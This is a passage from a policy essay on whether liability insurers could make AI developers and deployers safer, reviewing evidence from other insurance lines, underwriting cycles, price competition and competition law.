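The Financial Times's sources disagreed about the size of OpenAI's insurance cover, but all said it fell far short of the possible claims. The reports on Anthropic do not show how much its insurers contributed. EconoFact also found it unclear how much of the settlement Anthropic itself would pay.

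Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that "we may be unable to obtain coverage for certain AI-related liabilities", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic tried and failed to buy more cover. Anthropic also had little need of a small policy, since on 30 June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than 2,600 times the $50 million limit that Munich Re and AIUC advertise.

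### Whether an insurer could delay a release

Anthropic says it may delay, restrict or cancel a model's release if evaluations or monitoring show that the model needs more testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company also warns that this could hurt its competitive position. Pressure from an insurer that wanted more testing would have to outweigh that risk.

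Neither company's premiums are public, so suppose a developer of Anthropic's size pays $9 million a year for up to $300 million of coverage. Its insurer offers a 40 per cent discount, worth $3.6 million, if the developer spends an extra month testing each new model. Nuclear plants' premiums are reported to vary by at most 40 per cent. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If one delay cost the developer 1 per cent of a month's revenue, it would lose $56 million, more than 15 times the discount.

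With $30 billion of cover at the same rate, the premium would be $900 million and the discount $360 million, which would easily cover the cost of the delay. Trout argues that even crude premiums, based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, could slow the race between frontier developers by making them pay early for future damage. That argument depends on developers buying cover on this scale, which nobody sells.

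Underwriters often simulate a system's errors before they quote, even for a small policy, and the Hindustan Times report calls this a de facto audit. A refusal could embarrass a developer that is about to sell shares, but insurers don't normally announce refusals, and the developer can approach another insurer or go without insurance.

Directors' and officers' insurance, which protects executives from personal liability, may get more attention from the people who decide on releases. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses rising costs for this cover. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that this insurance could strengthen the voluntary agreement on internal controls that AI companies signed in September. He said an insurer could sometimes deny executives cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. Executives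 would then have a reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage staff from putting them in writing.

### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Frontier developers would insure one another against catastrophes and pay according to their risk and activity, and no single company would control the board. They would have reason to check on each other, because one company's disaster could turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident turned people against nuclear power. A mutual that had to pay for an escaped model would have reason to learn how its members train and test their models, including unreleased ones. It could also require the same precautions of every member, which matters because, on thezvi's reading, Anthropic's filing says the company will not slow down alone.

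Trout doesn't expect this to happen by itself. If ordinary insurers exclude catastrophes, the largest companies will probably use captive insurers, which are too dependent on their owners to restrain them. In his earlier paper, he therefore recommends a law requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophic risks and barring them from using captives to do it.

Even then, a mutual would find it hard to threaten a reckless member with expulsion. American insurers are exempt from much of federal competition law, but not from its rules against boycotts. Trout says the mutual therefore could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. It would probably need written safety rules to justify a refusal, and competing companies would have to agree on those rules.

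## How closely liability insurers have watched their policyholders

Trout's hopes for a mutual insurer are based on what insurers have done in other industries. Ben-Shahar and Logue made the general case for insurers as regulators, and the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey welcomed it in a 2012 review for Jotwell. But she cautioned that insurers' influence probably differs a good deal between types of insurance, and that some of the claims had not yet been tested.

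Most research asks whether insurers monitor their policyholders by inspecting them, advising them or setting conditions. Researchers can find that out by interviewing underwriters and reading policies. Showing that insurers reduced harm is much harder, because researchers have to estimate how much harm there would have been without the insurer.

Suppose 100 uninsured companies cause 100 accidents a year. They buy insurance, grow careless and cause 130. Their insurer then starts inspecting them, and the number falls to 115. The inspections prevented 15 accidents, but the companies still cause 15 more than they did before they were insured. In Trout's terms, moral hazard, *m*, is 30 and the harm that insurers prevent, *r*, is 15. A researcher who compares inspected companies with insured but uninspected ones will find the fall from 130 to 115 but miss the earlier rise from 100 to 130.

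### Directors' and officers' insurance

Almost every American public company buys directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which pays when shareholders sue over how executives ran the company. The legal scholars Tom Baker and Sean Griffith studied this insurance between 2005 and 2010. For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), they interviewed underwriters, actuaries, brokers and lawyers about how insurers choose customers and set premiums. They found that underwriters considered how a company was run, and gave more weight to its "culture" and "character" than to formal structures such as board committees.

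But an underwriter who examines a company doesn't necessarily try to change it. Baker and Griffith, in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, found that directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers did not monitor how their customers were run. According to Insurance Journal's summary, the insurers neither required nor provided loss prevention, and they let companies choose their own defence lawyers.

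*Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) summarises the rest of this research. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurers said they worked hard to price by risk, but the differences in price were small compared with the liabilities they insured, and no discount rewarded a specific precaution. One industry veteran recalled sending a customer detailed recommendations when his company was new. The customer sent them back, and he learned that customers "didn't want it in their files". Lawyers gave much the same reason for keeping investigators' advice out of reports on cyberattacks.

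Baker and Griffith's main explanation for the lack of monitoring is that executives buy the insurance with shareholders' money. Investors who own shares in many companies hardly need it, since a lawsuit against one company costs them little. Executives want lawsuits to end quietly and don't want an insurer to interfere with their decisions, so an insurer that insisted on reforms would lose the sale.

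Directors and officers (D&O) policies limit moral hazard in some ways. The company pays a large deductible, and the insurer's maximum payout is far below the possible damages in a case of egregious fraud. Policies also exclude fraud, but the exclusion applies only after a final court ruling that fraud took place, and most of these lawsuits settle before then.

In *Changing Guards*, Verstein (2022) argues that D&O insurers tolerate bad governance partly because they expect to recover their losses in later years. An insurer that pays $10 million this year and then charges an extra $2 million a year for five years gets its money back without having prevented anything. He proposes making companies change insurers at set intervals. An insurer that expected to lose the customer soon would have more reason to examine the company carefully before covering it, but less reason to spend money on advice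 that reduces losses slowly. For AI, the advice may matter more than the initial examination, because agents change so often after it.

*D&O Insurers as Climate Governance Monitors* (2023), which draws on interviews with industry experts, argues that D&O insurers have begun to monitor how companies manage climate risk because climate change threatens the insurance industry. Insurers may likewise take more interest in AI safety if they come to fear that a single failure could cause losses for many policyholders. They could also exclude AI risks from coverage, as some already have.

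### Advice about lawsuits

Employment practices insurance pays when workers sue over discrimination, harassment or unfair dismissal. For *Legal Intermediaries* (2015), Shauhin Talesh attended the industry's conferences, interviewed people there and read its policies and training materials. Insurers gave employers plenty of advice, but according to Trout's summary, most of it taught them how to avoid being sued and did little to promote a fair workplace.

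An insurer could save money in the same way on the hotel chain's refund agent by telling the chain to display a notice that the agent makes mistakes and that only written confirmation counts. Guests would then win fewer claims and the insurer would pay less, but the agent would invent cancellation rules just as often and do guests as much harm. Claims data alone therefore can't show that an insurer made anyone safer.

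Talesh later described cyber insurers as "compliance managers" because, as well as paying claims, they give customers lawyers, training and help after an attack. In 2021, he and Bryan Cunningham concluded that big data and AI had so far had only a minimal and "largely symbolic" effect on how these insurers behave. These studies use interviews, observation and documents, which are good evidence of what insurers offer but can't show whether attackers steal less data from insured companies.

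### Police forces, anaesthetists and law firms

Liability insurers have sometimes had a great deal of power over American police forces. In 2010 the small city of Maywood, California, lost its liability cover after a long run of claims, many of them against its police. The city disbanded the force and hired the county sheriff instead. Its insurer was a pool that cities had set up to insure one another. An insurer has more power over a city that can't operate without cover than over a large public company, which can usually find another insurer.

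Rappaport (2016) compares examples in which insurers appear to regulate police well with examples in which they don't, and uses the contrast to sort police misconduct into types. Trout counts police insurance among the successes. But cases like Maywood show only that insurers can force a change. To find out whether demanding insurers reduce misconduct, researchers would have to compare similar towns with and without them, and account for insurers demanding the most from the worst departments.

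Insurers of American doctors contributed to safer anaesthesia mainly by sharing data. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began its Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. Many of the worst injuries came from patients getting too little oxygen, sometimes because a breathing tube was in the wrong place. Reviewers judged that better monitors would have caught many of these errors in time. The society had adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, and the project's findings strengthened the case for devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath.

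In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about 2 in 10,000 in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 to 300,000. Other researchers have estimated a much smaller fall, and drugs and training also improved over the same period. Doctors did most of the work, reading insurers' closed claims and writing the standards. AI insurers could make a similar contribution by opening their closed claims to engineers, if their policyholders agreed.

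There is less evidence about law firms. Baker and Swedloff wrote in 2013 that scholars had asserted that insurers shape how lawyers practise, but that nobody had studied this systematically. Their later paper, *Liability Insurer Data as a Window on Lawyers’ Professional Liability*, compiled three decades of claims and premiums from sources including the largest insurer of big American law firms. Such data can show whether claims rose or fell, but not what they would have been without the insurers.

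Swedloff's *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance* suggests that law firms ask insurers for advice. Insurance can't restore the reputation a firm loses in a malpractice case, so an insured firm still wants to avoid one. The same could be true of a company whose customers would leave after an AI agent's mistake. It would need less pushing from its insurer, and the insurer would deserve less of the credit for its safety practices.

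### Drivers and fuel tanks

Researchers have measured harm most directly in motor insurance, and have found effects in both directions. Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia (2004), who found strong evidence that drivers take less care once they have insurance. Baker and Swedloff cite one study in which accident rates fell after insurers began to base premiums on drivers' past claims, and another in which artificially low premiums raised accident rates. Premiums seem to affect how people drive or how much they drive.

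Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied drivers who let an American insurer record their driving in return for a possible discount. According to Trout, safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and those who volunteered became 30 per cent safer. Distinguishing these two effects matters because an insurer that only attracted careful drivers would have fewer claims without preventing any accidents.

If "30 per cent safer" means a 30 per cent lower chance of an accident, monitoring would offset an increase in accident risk from moral hazard of up to about 43 per cent, since 1.43 × 0.7 is roughly 1. That would often be enough for insurance to reduce risk overall. However, the result applies to drivers who agreed to be monitored. Reckless drivers have more to lose by volunteering, and an AI company with poor safeguards could likewise decline its insurer's offer of a discount for sharing its AI agent's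 logs.

Some of the best evidence that insurers reduced harm comes from underground fuel tanks, such as those at petrol stations. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks from these tanks over 14 years. One American state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and left tank owners to buy private insurance. The researchers found that this change cut leaks by more than 20 per cent. Private insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners replaced or closed them.

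Trout reads this as a net regulatory effect, but the researchers compared private insurance with a public fund, and Trout himself expects public compensation funds to produce the worst moral hazard. Their comparison is like starting from 130 accidents in the earlier example. The study is strong evidence that risk-based prices can improve on careless insurance, but weaker evidence that tank owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance.

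Trout also cites Yin and colleagues' fuel tank study to support a broader claim, that insurers reduce harm mainly when losses are catastrophic. He contrasts it with two studies of everyday pollution. One found that insured companies polluted more, and the other found a weak improvement at best. But Yin and colleagues valued more than 3,000 avoided leaks at over $400 million, or around $130,000 each. That is closer to the losses an AI agent might cause in a bad week than to a catastrophe. Insurers may instead have succeeded with fuel tanks because they could easily check a tank's age and construction, which predicted leaks.

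| Line | How closely insurers monitor | Measured effect on harm | Strength of the evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors and officers | They examine companies before cover, then do little | No reduction shown | Weak; mostly interviews |
| Employment | Much advice, mainly on avoiding lawsuits | None measured | Weak; fieldwork and documents |
| Cyber | Questionnaires, required controls and, more recently, scans | Disputed | Weak; claims and premiums do not measure harm directly |
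| Police | Close in some places | None measured | Weak; individual cases |
| Anaesthesia | Insurers supplied files; doctors set standards | Deaths fell, by a disputed amount | Moderate for the standards, weak for insurers' share |
| Law firms | Advice, partly at the firms' request | None measured | Weak |
| Motor | Prices based on claims; optional recording of driving | About 30% safer when recorded | Strong for volunteers, not for insurance as a whole |
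| Fuel tanks | Prices based on the tank's condition | Over 20% fewer leaks | Strong, but compared with a public fund |

### Abraham and Schwarcz on damage control

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that people expect too much of insurers as regulators. Insurers do use deductibles, inspections and conditions, but these mostly correct a problem that insurance created. In the example above, Abraham and Schwarcz would not call it regulation when an insurer brings accidents down from 130 to 115, because there would have been even fewer accidents without insurance.

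They are especially doubtful about deductibles, which Ben-Shahar and Logue count among insurers' tools. If the hotel chain pays the first $100,000 of every loss, it has not insured that part. Trout replies that small deductibles can have effects out of proportion to their size, because even a small cost can stop people from making careless choices. He is right that this can make insurance less harmful, but a company with no insurance would be more exposed than one with a deductible, and so have more reason to be careful.

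In their view, insurers find it hard to go beyond damage control, partly because rivals can take over customers whom an insurer has paid to make safer. They accept that specialist insurers can do better, and they do not claim that insurers never try, since an insurer can profit by cutting losses faster than it cuts premiums.

Trout's definition of success is almost the same. The disagreement is about how often insurers meet it, and the studies above can't settle that. Only the studies of drivers and fuel tanks measured how much harm insurers' own practices prevented, and both compared one form of insurance with another. Abraham and Schwarcz therefore have good reason to say that supporters haven't proved a general effect. But in lines such as police insurance, hardly anyone has measured harm, so the lack of evidence there doesn't show that insurers failed.

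Their argument is also weaker for judgment-proof companies. Insurance adds little moral hazard for a start-up that already has little to lose, so even a modest requirement could leave the public safer.

### The lesson of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, apply this scepticism to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). They describe an October 2012 meeting of experts, convened by the US Department of Homeland Security to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked and reward customers who took them. Policies are renewed every year, so insurers could update their demands far faster than a legislature could pass laws.

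The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers did little to strengthen their customers' security. Insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums because they had not anticipated the surge. They also relied on questionnaires to assess customers, and most set prices by revenue and industry, though the older rate filings include some adjustments for security.

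*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) predicts that AI insurers will face the same problems in a worse form. It gives the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it. The victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. AI losses are also scattered across many lines of insurance, so no single group of underwriters gets the practice that cyber underwriters had. Engineers also agree less about which safeguards work, so an insurer could require the wrong ones.

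Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for some AI risks. Self-driving car crashes are public and may become frequent enough for insurers to predict. For years, insurers have also covered the performance of AI systems that do one narrow task. Schwarcz and Wolff think a chatbot's bad advice or an agent's mistaken transfer will be much harder to model, and they prefer rules that make companies report incidents.

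Trout, who works for AIUC, answered them in January 2026. He agrees that the early cyber insurance market disappointed, but says insurers have since learned from it. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on which precautions to require. He also thinks AI is easier to test than earlier technologies such as nuclear reactors, because a tester can attack a live chatbot thousands of times for little money.

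CSIS is less impressed by cyber insurance. It estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature and says it did so without building the infrastructure to verify customers' controls. Trout is probably right that the required precautions spread, since companies had to adopt them to get cover. Neither he nor his critics measure how many attacks the precautions prevented, and insurers' healthy loss ratios could have other causes.

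His historical examples have a similar weakness. Trout credits insurers with a share of the 90 per cent fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century. He also says workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers responsible and insurers had sent in safety engineers. But roads, cars and factories changed enormously over these periods, and government inspectors were also at work. The finding that tying premiums to an employer's record improved safety is better evidence, because it isolates something the insurer did.

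A growing market wouldn't settle the argument either. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that AI cover will develop as cyber insurance did, into what they call a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone. Schwarcz and Wolff could accept this prediction, because they argue that cyber insurers found a way to make money without making most customers much safer.

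### Trout's four conditions

Trout's main contribution is to explain why some insurers do more than others to prevent losses. He begins with how careless the policyholder would have been without insurance, then examines four factors that affect how hard insurers try.

Some policyholders are too costly to supervise. Insurers do little to make people more careful with everyday products, since there are millions of consumers, each a little different, and few could supply useful records, whereas a manufacturer can. Other customers need no supervision. People who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more, and an insurer may make more money by finding such people than by trying to make other customers more careful.

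Whether preventing harm saves an insurer the most money depends on the kind of risk. If a company can win lawsuits by arguing that it wasn't negligent, its insurer may prefer to pay for lawyers, as in employment insurance. Trout therefore wants clearer and stricter liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Delay also weakens the insurer's influence. Workers breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later, too late for higher premiums to make their employers more careful. Insurance may also attract crime, because a kidnapper or ransomware gang may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay.

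Insurance insiders told Trout that underwriters examine policies with limits above roughly $100 million much more closely than smaller ones. A loss of that size can hurt an insurer's results for the whole year, and one big customer costs less to inspect than hundreds of small ones.

Trout also thinks the kind of insurer matters a great deal. He says nearly all the best-known examples of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals, including some that insure large law firms. Members of a mutual gain directly from fewer accidents and often know when another member is cutting corners. Specialist insurers with outside shareholders can do well too, as nuclear insurers have. But mutuals may also attract companies that were already careful, so their good records don't prove that membership made anyone safer.

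The last condition is market structure. Trout cites research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopolies invest more in prevention, because they have no rivals to take over the customers they make safer. He warns, however, that a monopoly in liability insurance would have reason to bring the worst companies up to the usual standard but little reason to raise that standard. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with others in its industry, so a monopoly that invents a better safeguard could make its other customers look negligent for lacking it.

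### Which conditions AI meets

| Condition | Deployers and application developers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness before insurance | Mixed; customers notice many mistakes, but a start-up may be unable to pay for a large one | Probably serious, because they race for customers and could cause more damage than they can pay for |
| Policyholder | Many, varied and mostly small | A few large companies with expert staff |
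| Risk | Frequent, modest losses, some of them hidden or caused by criminals | Rare and severe losses, with almost no claims to learn from |
| Insurer | Specialist MGAs, but no mutual | Neither a specialist nor a mutual |
| Market | Several competing sellers | Little cover for the largest losses, and captives as an alternative |

An insurer of deployers could learn from experience fairly quickly. If it covered 200 refund agents, it would see many mistaken payments within a year or two and could compare agents with and without a daily spending cap. A cap is a little like the age of a fuel tank, since it is cheap to check and probably predicts large losses. The insurer would also learn about harm to the hotel from the number of wrong refunds, because the hotel loses the money directly. It would learn much less from that number about guests who received wrong advice and never complained.

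For these customers, the greatest risk is that insurers follow the employment pattern and sell legal protection as safety. A regulator or researcher could test for that by sampling the agents' answers before and after a company bought cover, and comparing the change with that at similar companies that had not yet bought any. If claims fell while the rate of wrong answers stayed the same, the insurer would mostly have improved the company's paperwork.

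Frontier developers have more room to improve, and there are few enough of them for an insurer to watch closely. But Trout's evidence about catastrophic losses is thinner than his evidence about everyday ones, and the mutual he proposes doesn't exist. The AI policies now on sale, with limits of up to $50 million, are well below the size at which underwriters usually start to look more closely.

Frontier developers, like the public companies that Baker and Griffith studied, are large, can do without any particular insurer, and leave the choice of policy to their executives. This is a reason for caution about David Sacks's suggestion that D&O insurers might hold AI executives to account for safety problems that staff had reported. An insurer could already write such a condition into its policy, but executives would probably choose a policy without it, as they have long chosen insurers that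 leave them alone.

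## Price competition and the loosening of safety conditions

Executives who dislike a safety condition can look for an insurer that leaves it out. This is easier in years when insurers are more eager for their business.

### The underwriting cycle

Insurers call the swing between cheap, plentiful cover and scarce, expensive cover the underwriting cycle. Suppose liability insurers have had three good years. Their capital, the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay in claims, has grown, and investors attracted by the profits add more. Each insurer can now take on more customers, but the number of customers has hardly changed, so insurers cut prices to win them from one another.

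After a few rounds of price cuts, in what the industry calls a soft market, underwriters look for other ways to win business. One shortens its application form, and another stops asking for an outside audit. These concessions may be easier to make than another price cut, because they don't reduce this year's premium and the extra claims come later.

Liability claims can take years to settle, so insurers may underprice policies for several more years before they notice. They then have to add to their reserves, the money set aside for past claims, which uses up capital. Some insurers fail and others stop selling that kind of cover. In the hard market that follows, the remaining insurers raise prices and ask harder questions, and customers that need insurance have to accept the terms. Profits then recover and capital returns.

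Trout expects insurers' safety work to vary with the market cycle. In a soft market, pressure to underprice may weaken their reasons to prevent losses, while a hard market gives them the money and leverage to insist on precautions.

Several studies have found that insurers' results in one year depend on those of the previous two, which can produce a cycle. For example, suppose the gap between this year's profit margin and its average equals 0.9 times last year's gap minus 0.5 times the gap the year before. After a shock, profits would rise and fall about once every seven years, with each swing smaller than the last. Mildenhall (2018), in *Where Is The Insurance Cycle?*, disputes that a predictable cycle ever existed, though he accepts that prices and capacity are volatile. If he is right, insurers will still relax their terms from time to time, but nobody can forecast when.

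### The liability crisis of the 1980s

In the mid-1980s, general liability insurance suddenly became expensive or hard to buy for many American companies. Prices had fallen in the years before, and economists have tried to explain both the fall and the rise.

Interest rates account for some of the change. An insurer invests premiums until it has to pay claims, so it can charge less when rates are high. To pay a $1 million claim in five years, it needs about $567,000 today at 12 per cent interest and $747,000 at 6 per cent. Falling rates can therefore raise the break-even price by nearly a third even if customers are no more dangerous. Another theory is that large losses use up insurers' capital and new capital is expensive to raise, so insurers sell less cover and charge more for it. This theory explains a hard market better than a soft one. Harrington, Niehaus and Yu reviewed the research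 in 2013 and concluded that premiums vary in ways that a model of perfect markets doesn't explain, according to *Loss Ratio Dynamics* (2022).

*Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (Harrington and Danzon, 1994) examines two possible reasons why some insurers charged too little before the crisis. One is moral hazard among the insurers. The owners of a weak insurer can lose only what they have invested, and customers have less reason to avoid it because state guaranty funds pay part of a failed insurer's claims. Such an insurer can sell cheap cover and hope that claims stay low. The other possible reason is that some insurers underestimated their future claims. In either case, careful rivals might match the low prices for a while to keep customers they had spent money to attract.

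Harrington and Danzon could not observe prices for identical policies. They looked instead at how much each insurer later raised its estimate of claims from 1980–82, since an insurer that had charged too little would probably have to raise it more. They found four patterns:

- Insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers generally grew faster and raised their estimates more, which suggests that reinsurance helped to hide low prices.
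- Mutuals generally grew more slowly and raised their estimates less than insurers owned by outside shareholders.
- Insurers that grew faster also raised their estimates more.
- Inexperienced insurers did not consistently do worse than experienced ones.

The first three fit the moral hazard explanation, and the last counts against honest error. But the tests depend on price differences between insurers, so the data would show less of the effect if careful insurers had matched the prices of reckless ones. Claims also turned out worse than expected across the industry.

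Three large insurers that failed in those years, Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty, had grown quickly in lines that were hard to price, such as toxic waste liability. According to Harrington, in *Public Policy and Property-Liability Insurance*, they relied heavily on managing general agents (MGAs), which could choose customers, set prices and arrange reinsurance. Some of the reinsurers failed too, and many others refused to pay, alleging that the insurers had concealed information. By the end of 1989 the three failures had cost guaranty funds almost $900 million.

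Harrington argues that fraud and mismanagement were only part of the cause, and that claims also rose unpredictably. J. Robert Hunter, who ran a consumer group, disagreed in a published reply that blamed greedy or incompetent managers. He quoted the head of AIG as saying that insurers had cut prices "to the point of absurdity" and said that Harrington's views resembled those of his insurance industry clients.

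Most of the newer AI cover comes from managing general agents (MGAs), which were also involved in the insurance failures of the 1980s. State regulators responded to those failures with model laws that require more oversight of MGAs, so similar failures in AI cover are a risk more than an expected outcome.

### The winner's curse

An insurer can also underprice by accident. Suppose an application developer with a true expected loss of $1.0 million a year asks five insurers for a quote. The insurers estimate the loss at $0.7 million, $0.85 million, $1.0 million, $1.15 million and $1.3 million, so their average is correct. Each needs 30 per cent of the premium for its costs, so each divides its estimate by 0.7. The developer accepts the lowest quote, which is $1.0 million. On average, the winner then spends $0.3 million on costs and $1.0 million on claims, and loses $0.3 million a year.

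When insurers compete on price, the one that wins the customer is the one that most underestimated the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse. An insurer can protect itself by assuming that a winning estimate is probably too low and charging more, but if it does so alone, it will lose the customer to one that doesn't.

Suppose the third insurer, whose estimate is correct, wants the developer to employ people to check its agent's largest transactions. As in the earlier pricing example, the checks cost $200,000 and cut the expected loss to $0.6 million.

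| Offer | Premium | Cost of checks | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate, no checks | $1.00 million | None | $1.00 million |
| Correct estimate, no checks | $1.43 million | None | $1.43 million |
| Correct estimate, checks, full discount | $0.86 million | $0.20 million | $1.06 million |
| Correct estimate, checks, 10 per cent discount | $1.29 million | $0.20 million | $1.49 million |

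If every insurer had estimated correctly, the developer would do the checks, get the full discount and save about $370,000. The optimistic insurer's quote beats that offer by $57,000, so the developer skips the checks and $400,000 of preventable losses happen each year. An insurer that is unsure whether the checks work, and so offers only a 10 per cent discount for them, looks more expensive than if it had not required them.

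The optimistic insurer could do even better by requiring the checks. By its own estimate, it could then charge $0.6 million, for a total of $0.8 million. But it would have to know that the checks work and pay to confirm that they take place. Competition therefore does the most harm to precautions whose benefits insurers can't measure, including many of those for AI agents.

Harrington and Danzon's finding about experience suggests that the winner's curse mattered little in general liability. It could matter more in AI, where insurers have few claims to bring their estimates closer together. Trout suggests that insurers' general dislike of uncertain risks protects them from the curse. But he also expects some insurers to deliberately underprice a new kind of cover to win customers and collect claims data before their rivals. Trout and colleagues point out that claims data about AI loses its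 value quickly, so buying it with low prices may be a bad investment.

### What happened to security conditions in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have been through most of a cycle recently enough for researchers to compare its phases.

| Period | Prices | Loss ratios | Security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Stable | 32.4% in 2017 | Mostly forms, which insurers seldom checked |
| Ransomware losses and hard market, from 2020 | Doubled or tripled for many customers | Rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 | Insurers began checking for multi-factor authentication and refusing companies without it |
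| Soft market, by 2025 | Favourable to buyers | Back to about the earlier level | Multi-factor authentication still a common condition |

Trout says insurers usually aim for a loss ratio between 40 and 60 per cent, and that a ratio below 40 suggests overpricing. By that measure, cyber insurance looked overpriced in 2017, even though it was a bad year for attacks in which the NotPetya malware alone caused $3 billion of insured losses. Such profits would attract new sellers, and they gave insurers little reason to annoy customers by checking their answers.

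Trout attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic, which few insurers foresaw. The move to remote work did give criminals more opportunities. But insurers had also accepted many untrue answers about multi-factor authentication, which probably made the losses worse.

Insurers seem to have kept requiring multi-factor authentication as prices fell. By 2025, Aon was describing the market as buyer-friendly, and an estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion of insured losses from the CrowdStrike failure had not pushed prices up much. Trout gave the requirement as an example of a condition of cover that year, and hyperexponential's pricing guide says most cyber policies include it. These two sources show only usual practice. No insurer or regulator seems to publish the share of policies that require multi-factor authentication, or how often insurers still check for it.

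The condition is fairly cheap to meet, and most large companies now meet it anyway, which helps it last because an insurer would win few customers by dropping it. The same is true of a daily cap on an AI agent's refunds. But employing people to check transactions costs the developer money every year, so a rival insurer can win its business immediately by not requiring them. In a soft market, AI insurers would probably keep the cap and drop the checks.

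### Competition for AI customers

In late 2026, insurance terms for AI vary by line of insurance. American general liability insurers, which were still raising prices in 2025 partly because of larger jury awards, have filed thousands of AI exclusions. Cyber insurers, which were competing hard for customers, have mostly not adopted them. This difference fits the insurance cycle, although general liability insurers may also be more exposed to AI lawsuits. Marsh's threat to send clients elsewhere shows how buyers and their brokers can push back when they have other insurers to choose from.

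Specialist sellers such as Armilla are competing mainly by offering higher coverage limits. There seems to be no public case of an AI insurer dropping a safety condition to win a customer, but the policies are private, so this might happen often without becoming public.

Some insurers never imposed the safety conditions. AIUC's customers have to pass an audit and repeated tests, whereas Testudo and several larger insurers sell cover without testing the AI. Each approach may suit some customers, but a developer that is in a hurry or expects to fail the tests has an obvious reason to choose an insurer that doesn't test. AIUC can keep its conditions as long as its certificate brings developers enough new contracts to pay for the audit. An insurer that requires the same work without offering a certificate has no comparable benefit to offer developers.

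### Brakes on lax competition

Reinsurers are well placed to stop insurers from relaxing their terms, because each one supplies capital to many competing insurers. Trout and colleagues want them to promote model wording, encourage common standards and track how much AI risk they have taken on. If the main reinsurers backed only AI policies with a payment cap, insurers that depend on them could not gain by leaving out the cap. But in the early 1980s, insurers appear to have used reinsurance to hide low prices. Reinsurers also compete with one another, and their own terms soften when capital is plentiful. They would need to inspect insurers' files before a loss, since refusing to pay afterwards does nothing for safety.

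A common standard, such as AIUC-1, would work like multi-factor authentication did in cyber insurance. If all the main insurers required it, a developer couldn't escape it by switching between them. But a new insurer could enter the market and offer cover without it. Brookings notes in *The Insurance Industry in America* that excessive competition among American malpractice insurers in the 1990s contributed to a later hard market, and that smaller insurers, especially recent entrants, then left. By the time a lax AI insurer left the market, its customers might have spent years without the safeguards.

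Lloyd's has more direct authority over its members. It reviews their business plans, and in 2018 it made them find remedies for the worst-performing tenth of their business. It also told them to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in 2020. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar deadline for ending silent AI cover. They also recommend that insurers report their number of AI policies, premiums and loss ratios to Lloyd's and American regulators. Since AIUC, Armilla and Testudo all sell through Lloyd's, its rules would reach much of the specialist market. But a loss ratio reveals bad underwriting only after claims arrive, so Lloyd's would learn more if it also asked how many applicants its members had tested.

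Regulators could also screen insurers by their finances. Trout warns of a race to the bottom if a law required AI companies to buy insurance but let them buy it from any insurer, and he would accept only insurers with a high financial strength rating. That would exclude the weakest insurers, but ratings aren't a reliable test. Mission, Integrity and Transit Casualty held the top rating from the main rating agency, A.M. Best, until shortly before regulators stepped in.

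Minimum prices are another option, but Harrington doubts that they would be better than monitoring insurers' pricing and risks. Minimum prices could also do harm, because insurers that can't compete on price might compete by dropping safety conditions.

A mutual or a single pool would remove most of the competition. Harrington and Danzon's results favour mutuals, and Trout expects less variation over the underwriting cycle in a concentrated market, as in American nuclear insurance. He suggests that governments could threaten the industry with a joint underwriting association, which would require insurers to cover together a risk that they would not take on separately. A mutual or pool could suit a handful of frontier developers, but it would be a poor fit for thousands of hotel chains and shops, which have very different risks and benefit when insurers compete to understand them.

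### What competition law permits

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 partly exempts American insurers from federal competition law for activities that states regulate, but it does not protect boycott, coercion or intimidation. Under this exemption, organisations such as the Insurance Services Office write standard policy forms and pool claims data to forecast losses, while each insurer sets its own prices. Congress ended most of the exemption for health insurers in 2021 but left it in place for liability insurers.

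Harrington predicted in 1991 that even without the exemption, courts would probably let insurers share data on paid claims and develop policy forms together, but would almost certainly not let them forecast future claims jointly. AI insurers could therefore set up a shared incident database and write a standard payment-cap clause with relatively little legal risk.

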